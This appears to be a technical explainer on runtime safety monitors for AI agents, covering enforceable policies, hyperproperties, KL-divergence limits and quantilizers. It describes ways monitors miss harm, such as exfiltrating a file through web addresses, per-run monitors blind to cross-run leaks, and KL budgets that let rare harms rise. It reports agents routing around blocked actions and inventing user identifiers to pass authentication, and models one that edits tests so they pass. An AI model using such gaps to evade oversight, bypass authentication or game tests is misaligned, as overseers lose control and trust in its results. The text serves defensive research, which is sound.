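# Runtime safety constraints for learned agents: which quantities can be monitored and what they guarantee

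## What a runtime safety constraint is and what it can claim

A runtime safety constraint is a limit on a number that can be calculated while an agent is learning or acting, together with a response when the number crosses that limit. Ordinary software has had such constraints for decades. An operating system checks each attempt to open a file, and a firewall checks each connection. Learned agents have a further need for them because no programmer wrote the rules by which they choose actions, so nobody can read those rules in advance to predict what the agents will do.

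Here, an agent is a program that repeatedly receives an observation and takes an action, which partly determines the next observation. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one run. During training, an algorithm runs the agent many times and adjusts the parameters, usually to make actions that earned a high reward more probable. During inference, the agent acts with its parameters fixed. A runtime constraint can apply in either phase.

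Many current agents consist of a large language model connected to tools. *PACE* (2026), a paper on restricting what such agents can do, describes one as a frozen policy that alternates free text with tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs, such as to read a file or send an email. The user's request, the tool results and any text an outsider has planted among them all affect the probabilities of the possible trajectories. An audit of a tool's description before deployment cannot enumerate how the agent would behave in every such context, which is a major reason to take measurements while the agent runs.

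### Quantity, limit and response

A company might give a software agent two tools, one that reads files and one that sends data over the network. The harmful event is the agent sending a confidential file to an outside host, a computer the company does not control. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can do this using only permitted steps. A user asks it to summarise a confidential quarterly document and draft a message about it. The user is allowed to read the document, and the agent is allowed to retrieve it, summarise it, write a draft and send messages. If a configuration error or a planted instruction puts an external address on the draft, these permitted steps leak confidential information.

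A constraint against the event needs a quantity, a limit and a response. The quantity could be the number of times in the current run that the agent has tried to send data outside after reading a confidential file, with a limit of zero. The response is that a gateway between the agent and the network refuses the call. The architecture in the five-plane paper acts earlier, removing the agent's permission to send anything externally for the rest of the session once it reads the confidential file. Other possible responses are to halt the program, ask a person or, in training, discard a parameter update.

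The monitored quantity can be a count of events, the spread of the policy's action probabilities, the policy's divergence from a trusted policy, the size of a gradient during training, or a score that a small classifier computes from the network's internal activations. The monitor is the procedure that computes the quantity and raises the alarm.

### From the number to the harm

Even if the count of forbidden sends stays at zero for a year, the company's security staff must make several assumptions about how the count is made and what it leaves out to conclude that no confidential file left the company.

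These guarantees assume that the sensor is correct. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which began the theory of what monitors can enforce, discusses nearly the same rule, a ban on sending messages after reading a file. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the definition of "send" must include all of them. For example, an agent can write a file's contents into a web address and then look up that address. A gateway that classes lookups as reading will not count this as a send. The guarantees also assume that the agent cannot alter the monitor's records. An agent that can write to the variable that stores the count could reset it.

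They must also have the right model of how the number relates to the harm. For the count, the model assumes only that the confidentiality labels are accurate and that data leaves only through sends. A divergence limit requires much more, including the premise that the trusted policy is safe and some argument that a small change in action probabilities means a small change in harm. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) illustrates the difference with an email and payments assistant. A program can check a cap on the total money transferred to one recipient by adding up the amounts. Checking a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients requires deciding whether a text contains personal information, which only a fallible judge can do.

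If a limit was set from past data, the cases it meets in use must resemble that data. A detector tuned on ordinary office requests may behave quite differently when an attacker writes the requests. The last assumption is that the monitor acts before the harm becomes irreversible. Nobody can recall a file once it has been sent to an outside host, so a monitor that reads the transcript an hour later can report the leak but can't stop or undo it.

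### Four kinds of claim

A constraint supports one of four kinds of claim, depending on which of these assumptions hold and whether anyone has proved the link between the monitored number and harm. The table gives an example of each for the file-sending agent, using invented figures.

| Kind of claim | Instance | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked event | While the gateway works, the agent cannot send data to an outside host after reading a confidential file. | All routes out pass through the gateway, the labels are right, and the agent cannot alter the gateway. |
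| Probability bound | The probability that a run contains a leak is at most 0.001. | A proof, and the truth of its assumptions, for example that new runs follow the same distribution as the calibration runs. |
| Measured error rate | On 2,000 labelled runs, the detector missed 3% of the leaks and flagged 1% of the harmless runs. | Accurate labels, and new runs that resemble the labelled ones. |
| Observed association | In the runs that ended in a leak, divergence from the trusted policy tended to be higher. | Nothing beyond the runs studied. |

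*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that blocks any tool call that doesn't comply with a written specification and then repeats its generation loop. A proof by induction over the steps of a run shows that every run that reaches the system's safe end state complies with the specification. Whether compliance prevents harm depends on what the specification contains. Barrier functions, which limit how fast a physical system may approach the edge of a safe region, support the same kind of claim if the model of the system is correct.

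Ray uses "certified" to mean either enforcement that holds if the answers about each action are correct, or a bound on risk under explicit statistical assumptions. He never uses it to mean universal safety. The distinction matters because a guarantee that an event is blocked is the strongest kind of claim, but it covers only that event. A guarantee that no data leaves through one particular tool may be less useful to the company than a measured miss rate of 3% for leaks by any route.

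### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists worked out which requirements a monitor can check long before learned agents existed, and their results carry over because they concern sequences of steps, whatever produces the steps. Write a run as $t = t_0 t_1 t_2 \dots$ and let a property $P$ be the set of runs that a rule allows. $P$ is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at a definite point, after which no continuation can repair the damage:

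$$t \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall u : \; t_0 \dots t_i \, u \notin P$$

where $u$ ranges over all continuations. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, use as an example the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A run breaks it if there are steps $i < j$ such that step $i$ is a file read and step $j$ a network write. The company's rule is the same with "confidential" and "outside" added, and the violation happens at step $j$.

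A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite run has some continuation that satisfies the property, so no finite run can refute it. "The agent eventually deletes every temporary copy of a confidential file" is a liveness property because the agent may still delete a copy, however long it has existed. "The agent deletes every copy within 100 steps" is a safety property, which a run violates if any copy remains after 100 steps. A monitor can therefore report a violation only if the constraint replaces "eventually" with a specific deadline.

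A monitor for a safety property usually needs some memory of the run, but many guards on language-model agents have none because they check each tool call separately. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this. In 22 of 60 runs, an agent built on an openly available model took steps that each passed a local check but together went beyond what the user had consented to. A guard that checked only whether actions fitted the user's task made no measurable difference, while a guard that considered the combination of steps eliminated the failures. The experiment was small, but it is clear enough why the simpler guard failed. Catching the violations required information from the whole run, which that guard did not use.

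*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, goes further and says that runtime monitoring methods generally give only one-step or short-horizon guarantees. That seems too broad for monitors with memory, since the theorem on temporal constraints covers complete runs. The claim is fairer as a description of the gap between rules about actions and the safety of a whole task. The survey finds that no current system bridges this gap reliably at scale.

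### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

Schneider asked which policies a mechanism can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to break the policy. He derived three requirements from that description.

1. The policy must judge each run by itself, because the mechanism has only the current run to go on.
2. If a finite run is unacceptable, all its continuations must be unacceptable too. The mechanism cannot let a bad run proceed in the hope that later steps will redeem it, since the program might stop at any moment.
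3. Every unacceptable run must become unacceptable after finitely many steps, because the mechanism has to reject it at some point.

A policy that meets all three is a safety property. This gives Schneider's result that no mechanism of this kind can enforce a policy that is not a safety property.

The mechanism for the rule about files is an automaton, a machine with a finite or countable set of states. This one has two states, "no confidential file read yet" and "confidential file read", and the first read of a confidential file moves it from one to the other. The second state has no transition for an outside send, so the mechanism terminates the run if the agent attempts one. Several such automata can run in parallel to enforce all their policies.

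The result also permits a mechanism to enforce a stricter policy than its designers want, as the file rule does. The company wants to keep the contents of the file from leaving, but the automaton blocks the agent from sending anything outside after it reads the file, including a harmless search for a public web page. At the extreme, a mechanism that stops every agent at its first step enforces every safety property that allows a program to do nothing. Theorists therefore require a mechanism to be transparent, meaning that it leaves compliant runs alone, as well as sound, meaning that it stops runs that violate the policy.

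Schneider himself pointed out that the converse of his result fails, because some safety properties cannot be enforced. His example is a rule that no user may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The rule is broken at a definite moment, but by the passing of time, which no mechanism can stop. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) builds a general theory from this observation by dividing actions into those a mechanism can prevent and those it can only observe. Its example of an enforceable rule is "No login within three time units of a failure", because the mechanism can refuse logins even though it cannot prevent failures. Its example of an unenforceable rule is "Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units", because a tick of the clock breaks it. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett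 and Schneider, 2006) also corrected Schneider's original account by adding the requirement, as Basin and colleagues note, that a program be able to decide whether a run complies.

This is the difference between detecting a violation and preventing one. If all the agent's traffic passes through the gateway, the gateway can prevent an outside send. But if the agent can start another program that opens its own connection, and the company only logs such connections, the company can observe the send but not prevent it, and even a complete log won't reduce the number of leaks.

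Ray extended the theory to gates that approve, block or replace an agent's tool calls before they take effect. When the gate's checks on each action return correct results, it can enforce a policy soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise the acceptable finite runs. Some monitors for ordinary programs can enforce more policies because they can hold an action back and insert it later. For example, such a monitor can guarantee that a confirmation follows every payment by withholding the payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate that must decide on each payment immediately cannot enforce this policy soundly and transparently, because it cannot retract an approved payment if no confirmation comes, and blocking the payment would disrupt runs in which the confirmation would have come.

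Unlike detection, prevention changes what the agent does next. Schneider's mechanism terminates the program, but an agent that receives a refusal usually carries on. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that models find other unsafe paths after a guard blocks the direct one, and that they invent user identifiers to get past authentication checks. Error rates measured on runs without a gate therefore may not hold once the gate is in place, as Ray shows formally.

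### Properties that no single run shows

Some requirements concern what a system would have done under other circumstances. For example, an agent might read a confidential file about a planned merger, then fetch one public web page if the merger is going ahead and another if it is not. The agent never sends the file, and each run on its own consists of a permitted read and a harmless request. But an outsider who knows the pattern and sees which page the agent fetched learns whether the merger is going ahead.

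The requirement that rules this out is non-interference: secret inputs must make no difference to what an outsider observes. One version, which Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives under the name observational determinism, compares every pair of runs in the set $T$ of runs that the system can produce:

$$\forall t, t' \in T : \; \mathrm{public}(t) = \mathrm{public}(t') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{observed}(t) = \mathrm{observed}(t')$$

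A policy might require that any two runs with the same public inputs look the same from outside. This is a hyperproperty, a condition on a set of runs rather than on each run. It fails Schneider's first requirement, so a mechanism that halts single runs cannot enforce exactly this policy.

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and raises no false alarms cannot detect any violation that consists of a difference between runs, however capable the model inside it. Their example is a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy, and whose choice of which free slots to offer might depend on the reasons. Any single run satisfies this requirement, because a run always agrees with itself, so any alarm based on one run flags a run that is compliant on its own. Consistent with this proof, nine language models in their experiment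 almost always approved a constructed violation when judging one action at a time, but flagged it when they had both runs.

When an agent chooses at random, as language models normally do, two runs can differ even if no secret leaks. The requirement should then be that the secret doesn't affect the probabilities of the observable outputs. A single run can't show whether this holds either, because any output a leaking agent might produce could also come from a safe one. Comparing many runs under different secrets helps, but it gives only statistical evidence.

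A monitor can avoid this difficulty by enforcing a stricter rule that can be checked on a single run. For example, banning all outside sends after a confidential read prevents the leak by stopping the agent from fetching either web page, provided the ban covers every channel and an outsider can't learn anything from when the agent stops. But the ban also stops an agent that would have fetched the same page whatever the file contained, which is the kind of interference that transparency was meant to rule out.

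### An average and a limit on each run

Many methods for training agents limit an average over runs, such as the expected cost per run, and such a limit is also a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider use response times as an example. Requiring the mean response time within each run to be less than one second is a condition on single runs, but requiring the mean over all runs to be less than one second is not, because rare runs with very long delays are acceptable if the other runs are fast enough.

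A limit of 0.01 leaked files per run on average allows an agent that leaks one file in every hundred runs, or one that leaks a hundred files in one run out of ten thousand. No single run breaks this limit, so there is no step at which a monitor could intervene to enforce it. A cap on the total leaked within each run is a safety property as long as no step can lower the total, because a run that has passed the cap then stays above it. A gate can enforce the cap by refusing the action that would exceed it.

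An average does imply something about single runs. If $C$ is the number of files leaked in a run, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(C \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[C]$$

so an average of at most 0.01 means that at most one run in a hundred, in expectation, contains any leak. That is a probability bound, and at a thousand runs a day it is compatible with ten leaks every day.

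## Divergence from a trusted policy: how it is computed and what it bounds

Suppose the company's file-sending agent has leaked a confidential file about once in a million runs, and its developers then train it further to make it more useful. The old runs are evidence only about the old policy. But if the new policy gives nearly the same probability to every trajectory, leaks cannot have become much more common. To apply this reasoning as a runtime constraint, a monitor computes how far the current policy has diverged from a trusted or earlier reference policy, and the developers discard the update or stop training when the divergence passes a set limit. How much protection this gives depends on which measure of divergence they limit.

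### Four measures

Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability of an outcome $x$ under the current policy and $\pi_0(x)$ its probability under the reference. The outcome can be a single action or a whole trajectory. The ratio $w(x) = \pi(x)/\pi_0(x)$ equals 1 wherever the two policies agree. The usual measures are total variation, KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), chi-squared divergence and the maximum probability ratio:

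$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac12 \sum_x |\pi(x) - \pi_0(x)| \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \ln w(x)$$

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi_0(x)\,(w(x)-1)^2 \qquad M = \max_x w(x)$$

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same event. The other three measures use the ratio of the current policy's probability to the reference policy's. KL divergence is the average natural log of this ratio under the current policy, measured in nats. Chi-squared divergence is the average squared difference between the ratio and 1 under the reference policy, and $M$ is the ratio's largest value.

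They differ most in how they treat an outcome that used to be rare. If a leak goes from one run in a million to one in a thousand, its ratio is 1,000. That outcome adds about 0.0005 to the total variation and 0.007 nats to the KL divergence, which a developer could easily overlook. It adds about 1 to the chi-squared divergence and pushes the maximum ratio to at least 1,000. The measures also obey an ordering,

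$$\mathrm{KL} \le \ln(1+\chi^2) \le \ln M,$$

so a cap on the ratio limits the other two, while a limit on KL leaves the ratio free to be very large for rare outcomes.

Schulman notes in *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020) that when two distributions are close, a broad family of divergences, including KL, are nearly proportional to one another. The choice of divergence therefore matters little for small, smooth changes, but it matters a great deal for rare events, whose probability can grow a thousandfold while the distributions remain close overall.

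KL divergence is not symmetric. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, which papers on language models call the reverse KL, averages over what the current policy does, while $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ averages over what the reference does. "KL" below means the first unless otherwise noted.

### From tokens to trajectories

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probabilities for its tokens and the environment's probabilities for each tool result or user reply. Both policies face the same environment, so its factors cancel in the ratio. What remains is a sum over the agent's own tokens:

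$$\ln\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_0(y_t \mid h_t)}$$

where $\tau$ is the trajectory, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ and $h_t$ everything in the agent's context before it. Nobody needs a model of the environment to compute this. The cost is one pass of the reference network over the text that the agent has produced, since the agent's own probabilities are available from when it wrote the text.

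Averaging both sides over the current policy's runs shows that the KL divergence of a whole sequence is the expected sum of the KL divergences at each token, which is the form *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses for text. Even an average of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a run of 10,000 tokens. Two agents with the same average per token can differ a hundredfold in divergence per run if one agent's runs are a hundred times longer, and a monitor that reports only the average per token does not show this difference.

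The contexts $h_t$ must also come from the current policy. If the developers measure per-token divergence on stored conversations from the old agent, the sum leaves out the situations that only the new agent gets into.

### Estimating KL from samples

An exact figure for a trajectory would require a sum over every text the agent could write, so training software estimates it from the tokens the agent did write. For a sampled token let $r = \pi_0(y_t \mid h_t)/\pi(y_t \mid h_t)$. Three estimators are common:

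$$k_1 = -\ln r \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12 (\ln r)^2 \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \ln r$$

The first estimator follows directly from the definition and is correct on average, but Schulman points out that it is negative for about half of all samples, although the true divergence never is. The second is never negative, since disagreement between the policies in either direction increases it, but its average is slightly wrong. The third adds $r - 1$ to the first. This term averages to zero under the current policy, so it keeps the estimate unbiased while canceling much of the first estimator's fluctuation. The third estimator is also never negative, because $\ln r \le r - 1$.

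Schulman tested the KL estimators on two pairs of normal distributions with standard deviation 1, one pair with means 0.1 apart and the other with means 1 apart. The table gives each error as a multiple of the true KL.

| Estimator | Bias, true KL 0.005 | Standard deviation, true KL 0.005 | Bias, true KL 0.5 | Standard deviation, true KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| $k_2$ | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
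| $k_3$ | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

For the first pair, estimating the divergence with a standard error of a tenth of its true value takes about 40,000 independent samples with $k_1$ and about 200 with $k_3$. The difference is largest when the divergence is small, as it would be under a strict limit.

The monitor can remove the part of the noise that comes from the agent's choice of token by summing over the whole vocabulary at each position, since the network has already computed a probability for every token. *KDRL* (2025) describes this full-vocabulary calculation as a way to reduce variance, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* develops an estimator by Rao–Blackwellization, which replaces a random quantity with its conditional average. The full calculation takes more memory, because the monitor must handle two complete distributions at every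 position, each often with more than 100,000 entries. Some sampling error remains because the contexts are still random.

This sampling error is serious for rare harms. If an event has risen from one in a million runs to 1.2% of runs, each occurrence adds more than 9 nats to the trajectory's log ratio. But more than half of 50-run samples will contain no occurrence, and an estimate from such a sample will usually look reassuringly low.

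The estimators also assume that the tokens come from the distribution whose probabilities the monitor uses. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that on tokens from any other source, the $k_3$ average no longer estimates either KL divergence. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, describe a training run with this mismatch. The run generated text at temperature 0.7, which sharpens the policy's probabilities, and with top-p 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens, but the software computed $k_3$ from the unmodified probabilities. They therefore treat their logged KL as a diagnostic and not as an unbiased estimate.

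### Values and gradients

A monitor needs only the value of the divergence. Most reinforcement learning for language models instead subtracts a penalty $\beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}$ from the reward to keep the policy close to the trusted policy during training. The penalty works through its gradient, the direction in which it pushes the parameters, and an estimator can give the correct value of the divergence but the wrong gradient.

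The reason is that changing the parameters changes both the log ratio and the tokens the agent samples. Software that differentiates the estimate on fixed samples accounts only for the change in the log ratio. Tang and Munos show that the resulting gradient for $k_1$ averages to zero, so the penalty adds only noise. For $k_3$ it averages to the gradient of the reversed divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$. The estimator $k_2$ gives the right gradient even though it is biased. When they tried to reduce the divergence between two small distributions by differentiating $k_1$, the divergence grew. For sequences, adding up per-token gradients also ignores the effect of each token on later ones.

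Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with different versions of the penalty. Subtracting $k_1$ from the reward, which gives an unbiased gradient, kept training stable and produced models that performed better than those trained with the biased versions, including on subjects outside the training data. Differentiating $k_1$ as part of the loss made training unstable at several penalty strengths. Training collapsed when $k_3$ was put in the reward. Differentiating $k_3$ in the loss, the common choice in published code, was stable even though its gradient is biased.

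That last result doesn't hold everywhere. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports severe instability and gradient spikes with $k_3$ in diffusion language models. The estimator there exponentiates the log ratio of an entire text, which probably explains the spikes. In the same experiments, the $k_1$ estimate fell far below zero. A clearly negative average means the estimate has failed, so a monitor can use it as a warning sign. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of $k_3$ with the gradient of $k_2$, and both are correct on average if the samples come from the current policy.

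Practitioners don't ordinarily derive guarantees from these readings. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* says they watch the KL curve during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. This observed association is useful, but the definitions support a stronger claim.

### How far an event's probability can rise

Choose an event $E$, such as "the run contains a leak". Let $p$ be its probability under the reference policy and $q$ its probability under the current policy. Now ignore everything about a run except whether the event happened. Within the group of runs that contain a leak, Jensen's inequality for the convex function $x \ln x$ gives

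$$\sum_{\tau \in E} \pi(\tau) \ln\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} \;\ge\; q \ln\frac{q}{p}$$

and the same step applies to the runs that contain none. Adding the two inequalities gives

$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The left side is the KL divergence between two biased coins. Grouping outcomes can reduce the KL divergence between the policies but cannot increase it (the data-processing inequality). For a given $p$ and KL budget, the highest probability the event can have is the largest $q$ that satisfies the original inequality. This bound is exact because a policy can reach it by multiplying the probability of every leaking run by $q/p$ and scaling the probabilities of all other runs by a common factor so that the total is 1.

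Pinsker's inequality is better known and easier to use:

$$|q - p| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

It does not account for how rare the event was. The same grouping argument applied to chi-squared divergence gives $q \le p + \sqrt{\chi^2\, p(1-p)}$, and a ratio cap gives $q \le Mp$. The table shows each bound for an event that the reference policy causes once in a million runs.

| Limit over the whole run | Highest probability of the event | From Pinsker's inequality |
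|---|---|---|
| KL of 0.1 nats | about 1.2% | about 22% |
| KL of 10 nats | about 76% | no limit |
| Chi-squared divergence of 1 | about 0.1% | – |
| Probability ratio of 10 | 0.001%, or one in 100,000 | – |

Suppose the reference policy causes an event in one run in a million, so $p = 10^{-6}$. A budget of 0.1 nats, which most developers would regard as strict, lets the event become up to 12,000 times more common. A budget of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 10,000 tokens, which allows the event in about three runs out of four. Making the event certain requires $\ln(1/p)$, or 13.8 nats, so a budget of that size or larger does not limit the event's probability at all. Because this threshold grows only logarithmically in $1/p$, a much safer reference helps less than one might expect. If the reference causes the event once in a billion runs, a budget of 10 nats still allows it in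 about 52% of runs.

The limits in the table are not equally strict as constraints on the policy, so it is fairer to compare the bounds they give for a single policy. Suppose a policy's ratio never exceeds 10. Its chi-squared divergence is then at most 9, and its KL divergence is at most 2.3 nats. The ratio limit bounds the event's probability at 0.001%, the chi-squared limit alone at about 0.3%, and the KL limit alone at about 20%.

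The bound also depends on the direction of the divergence. A limit of 0.1 nats on the reversed divergence, the one that gradient descent on $k_3$ reduces, allows about 9.5%.

These results are probability bounds, the second of the four kinds of claim. They are relative to the reference policy, so if the reference leaks often, a policy that diverges little from it will leak often too. They also hold only for the distribution of prompts and contexts on which someone measured the divergence. But they cover every event at once, so the company doesn't have to define "leak" for the monitor, or detect one, for the bound to apply to leaks.

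The company does need to know $p$, the reference policy's leak probability. If the reference policy has completed 10,000 runs without a leak, the company can say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 0.03%, which is 300 times the one in a million used in the example. With $p$ at 0.03%, the budget of 0.1 nats allows a leak probability of about 2.8% instead of 1.2%, and the cap of 10 on the ratio allows 0.3% instead of 0.001%. The ratio cap still gives the tighter bound, but that bound depends more heavily on evidence about the reference policy.

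### Quantilizers and other ways to cap the ratio

No sample can establish a maximum ratio, because the outcome with the largest ratio may not appear in it. The cap has to follow from how the policy chooses. Jessica Taylor proposed a class of policies whose ratio is capped this way in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the problem it addresses with an agent that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it accidentally causes a crash.

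A quantilizer starts from a reference distribution over actions, such as what a human would do, and a utility function that scores them. It ranks the actions by utility, keeps the best-scoring fraction $\alpha$ of the reference distribution's probability, and draws at random from that part in proportion to the reference probabilities. With $\alpha = 0.1$ it picks a random action from the top tenth. Every action in that part becomes ten times more likely and every other action becomes impossible, apart from one on the boundary. The ratio therefore never exceeds $1/\alpha$, and for any non-negative cost $c$, whether or not the designers thought of it,

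$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

A quantilizer also achieves the most utility of any policy under the same cap, because it raises the probability of the best actions to the permitted maximum before it uses any others. At $\alpha = 1$ it imitates the reference. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, it approaches an ordinary maximiser and the bound disappears.

The same cap applies to a simpler procedure, which draws $n$ complete answers from the reference policy and delivers the one with the highest score. It can deliver a harmful answer only if at least one of the $n$ draws is harmful, which has probability at most $np$, where $p$ is the probability that a single draw is harmful. If $p$ is one in a million and the system draws ten answers, the probability of delivering a harmful one is below one in 100,000, whatever scoring function is used.

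Both methods become harder to use over many steps because the ratios multiply. An agent that picks from the top tenth at each of six steps has a cap of $10^6$ for the run. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance under the trusted policy, that cap allows it in every run. A cap of 1.001 per token grows to about 22,000 over 10,000 tokens and allows the same event in up to 2.2% of runs. Drawing whole trajectories and choosing among them would avoid the multiplication, but an agent that sends real emails would need a simulator to do this, because it can't try ten complete runs and keep one.

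Training with a KL penalty also implies a cap, but it is often too loose to be useful. The policy that exactly maximises reward minus $\beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}$ is proportional to $\pi_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$, where $R(x)$ is the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its ratio to $\pi_0(x)$ is at most $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 for $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$. Shah and colleagues used both values of $\beta$. Actual training stops short of the exact optimum, so even this cap is not guaranteed for the network that developers deploy.

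### A reference that moves

Many training methods keep each update small by comparing the new policy with the one just before it. Constrained reinforcement learning can provide a provable bound on cost for each such update. But bounding the probability of an event requires the divergence from the policy whose event rate is known, and there is no simple way to calculate that from the divergences between successive policies.

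Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation*, give a short example. They study robots whose control network turns random noise into movements, and they adapt the robot by changing only the distribution of the noise. Suppose each update shifts the mean of a bell-shaped noise distribution by the same vector $v$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1}\,\|\,\pi_k) = \tfrac12\|v\|^2 \qquad\text{but}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_K\,\|\,\pi_0) = \tfrac12 K^2\|v\|^2.$$

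In one dimension, with a shift of 0.1 per update, each update diverges from the previous policy by 0.005 nats. After 100 updates, these divergences sum to 0.5 nats, but the divergence from the starting policy is 50 nats. The probability of a draw above 4.75 rises from about one in a million at the start to more than one half after 48 updates, even though no single update looked unusual.

Measuring divergence from the trusted policy requires a frozen copy of it, whatever reference the training algorithm uses internally. This means storing a second network and running it on the agent's text. A slowly moving anchor, such as the exponential moving average in *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), can't replace the frozen copy because it is designed to follow the policy being trained.

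Lu and colleagues also show how the data-processing inequality can reduce the computation needed for monitoring. As long as the control network stays fixed, the divergence between the new and old movements cannot exceed the divergence between the new and old noise, which has an exact formula when the noise is Gaussian. They note that none of this bounds collisions or forces. Their average is taken over a fixed set of situations, whereas an adapted robot's own movements affect which situations it encounters, and a collision bound would also need the original robot's collision rate. Their evidence on physical harm is an observed association from one online experiment with 32 collected runs, in which a robot placing beads made unintended contact with the table and some components of its noise approached the permitted limit during training.

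### Prompts and parameter changes that the measurement misses

Latif and colleagues describe a gap that can arise even when the reference policy is frozen and the measured divergence is low. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt, with a KL penalty towards the starting model. A safety instruction preceded every request during training but was left out of the test, because users of an openly available model cannot be relied on to add one.

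The logged KL stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token. Pinsker's inequality bounds the change in the rate of unsafe responses, but only for the prompts and instructions under which the KL was measured. A bound for ordinary chat would require measuring the KL there, which was not done as part of the training penalty. In the test, the unsafe rate was 15.44% before training and 15.25% after, a difference that could easily be chance. The example therefore shows no rise in harm, but the low KL could not have ruled one out.

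The reading of 0.0019 nats per token was also less strict than it looks. Responses averaged roughly 750 to 800 tokens, so it would amount to about 1.5 nats per response. If that figure is accurate, Pinsker's inequality would allow the unsafe rate to change by more than 80 percentage points, even on the training prompts.

An expansion of the KL for small changes in the parameters shows how a policy can stay close on some prompts and drift on others. If $u$ is the change in the parameters from the reference, then

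$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{training prompts}}[\mathrm{KL}] \approx \tfrac12\, u^{\top} F u$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the reference policy's log probabilities on those prompts are to each direction of change. Some directions hardly affect the responses to the training prompts, and $F$ gives them almost no weight. Suppose $F$ has a value of 100 along one direction and 0.0001 along another. A budget of 0.005 nats then allows a move of 0.01 along the first and a move of 10 along the second. Parameters that matter only for requests in a language missing from the training data would belong to the second kind. Training could change them a great deal, the KL on the training prompts would hardly register it, and the policy's answers in that language could become quite different.

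Latif and colleagues instead pull the parameters back towards their starting values with equal strength in every direction, a constraint that doesn't depend on the choice of prompts. They combine this with a training method that perturbs the parameters at random and moves towards the perturbations that earned more reward. On 200 ordinary chat prompts, the unsafe rate was 9.94% with the pull and 13.75% without it. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the same model supplied the training reward and judged the test responses. The strength of the pull also depends on how the network's parameters are scaled. A distance between parameters does not by itself limit the probability of any event, so the measured improvement comes with no bound on the unsafe rate.

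## Why a divergence limit can fail when the agent optimises a flawed reward

The event bound describes the worst policy that fits within a KL budget. Random drift would rarely bring a policy close to that worst case, because most changes to a policy are unrelated to leaks or any other particular harm. But training raises the probability of whatever earns reward, and the reward is nearly always a proxy for what the designers want. If the proxy gives a harmful output a high score, training uses the KL budget to make that output more likely. The result is reward hacking, in which the policy earns high proxy reward without producing the outcome the designers wanted.

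Suppose a programming agent earns a reward of 1 if a set of tests passes and 0 otherwise. The task is too hard for it, but in one run in a thousand the reference policy edits the tests so that they pass. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a rewarded run by about 22,000, so it edits the tests in about 96% of runs. Its divergence from the reference is 6.4 nats, all of it due to the change in how often it edits the tests. A harmless change of writing style could produce the same divergence.

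### True reward rises and then falls

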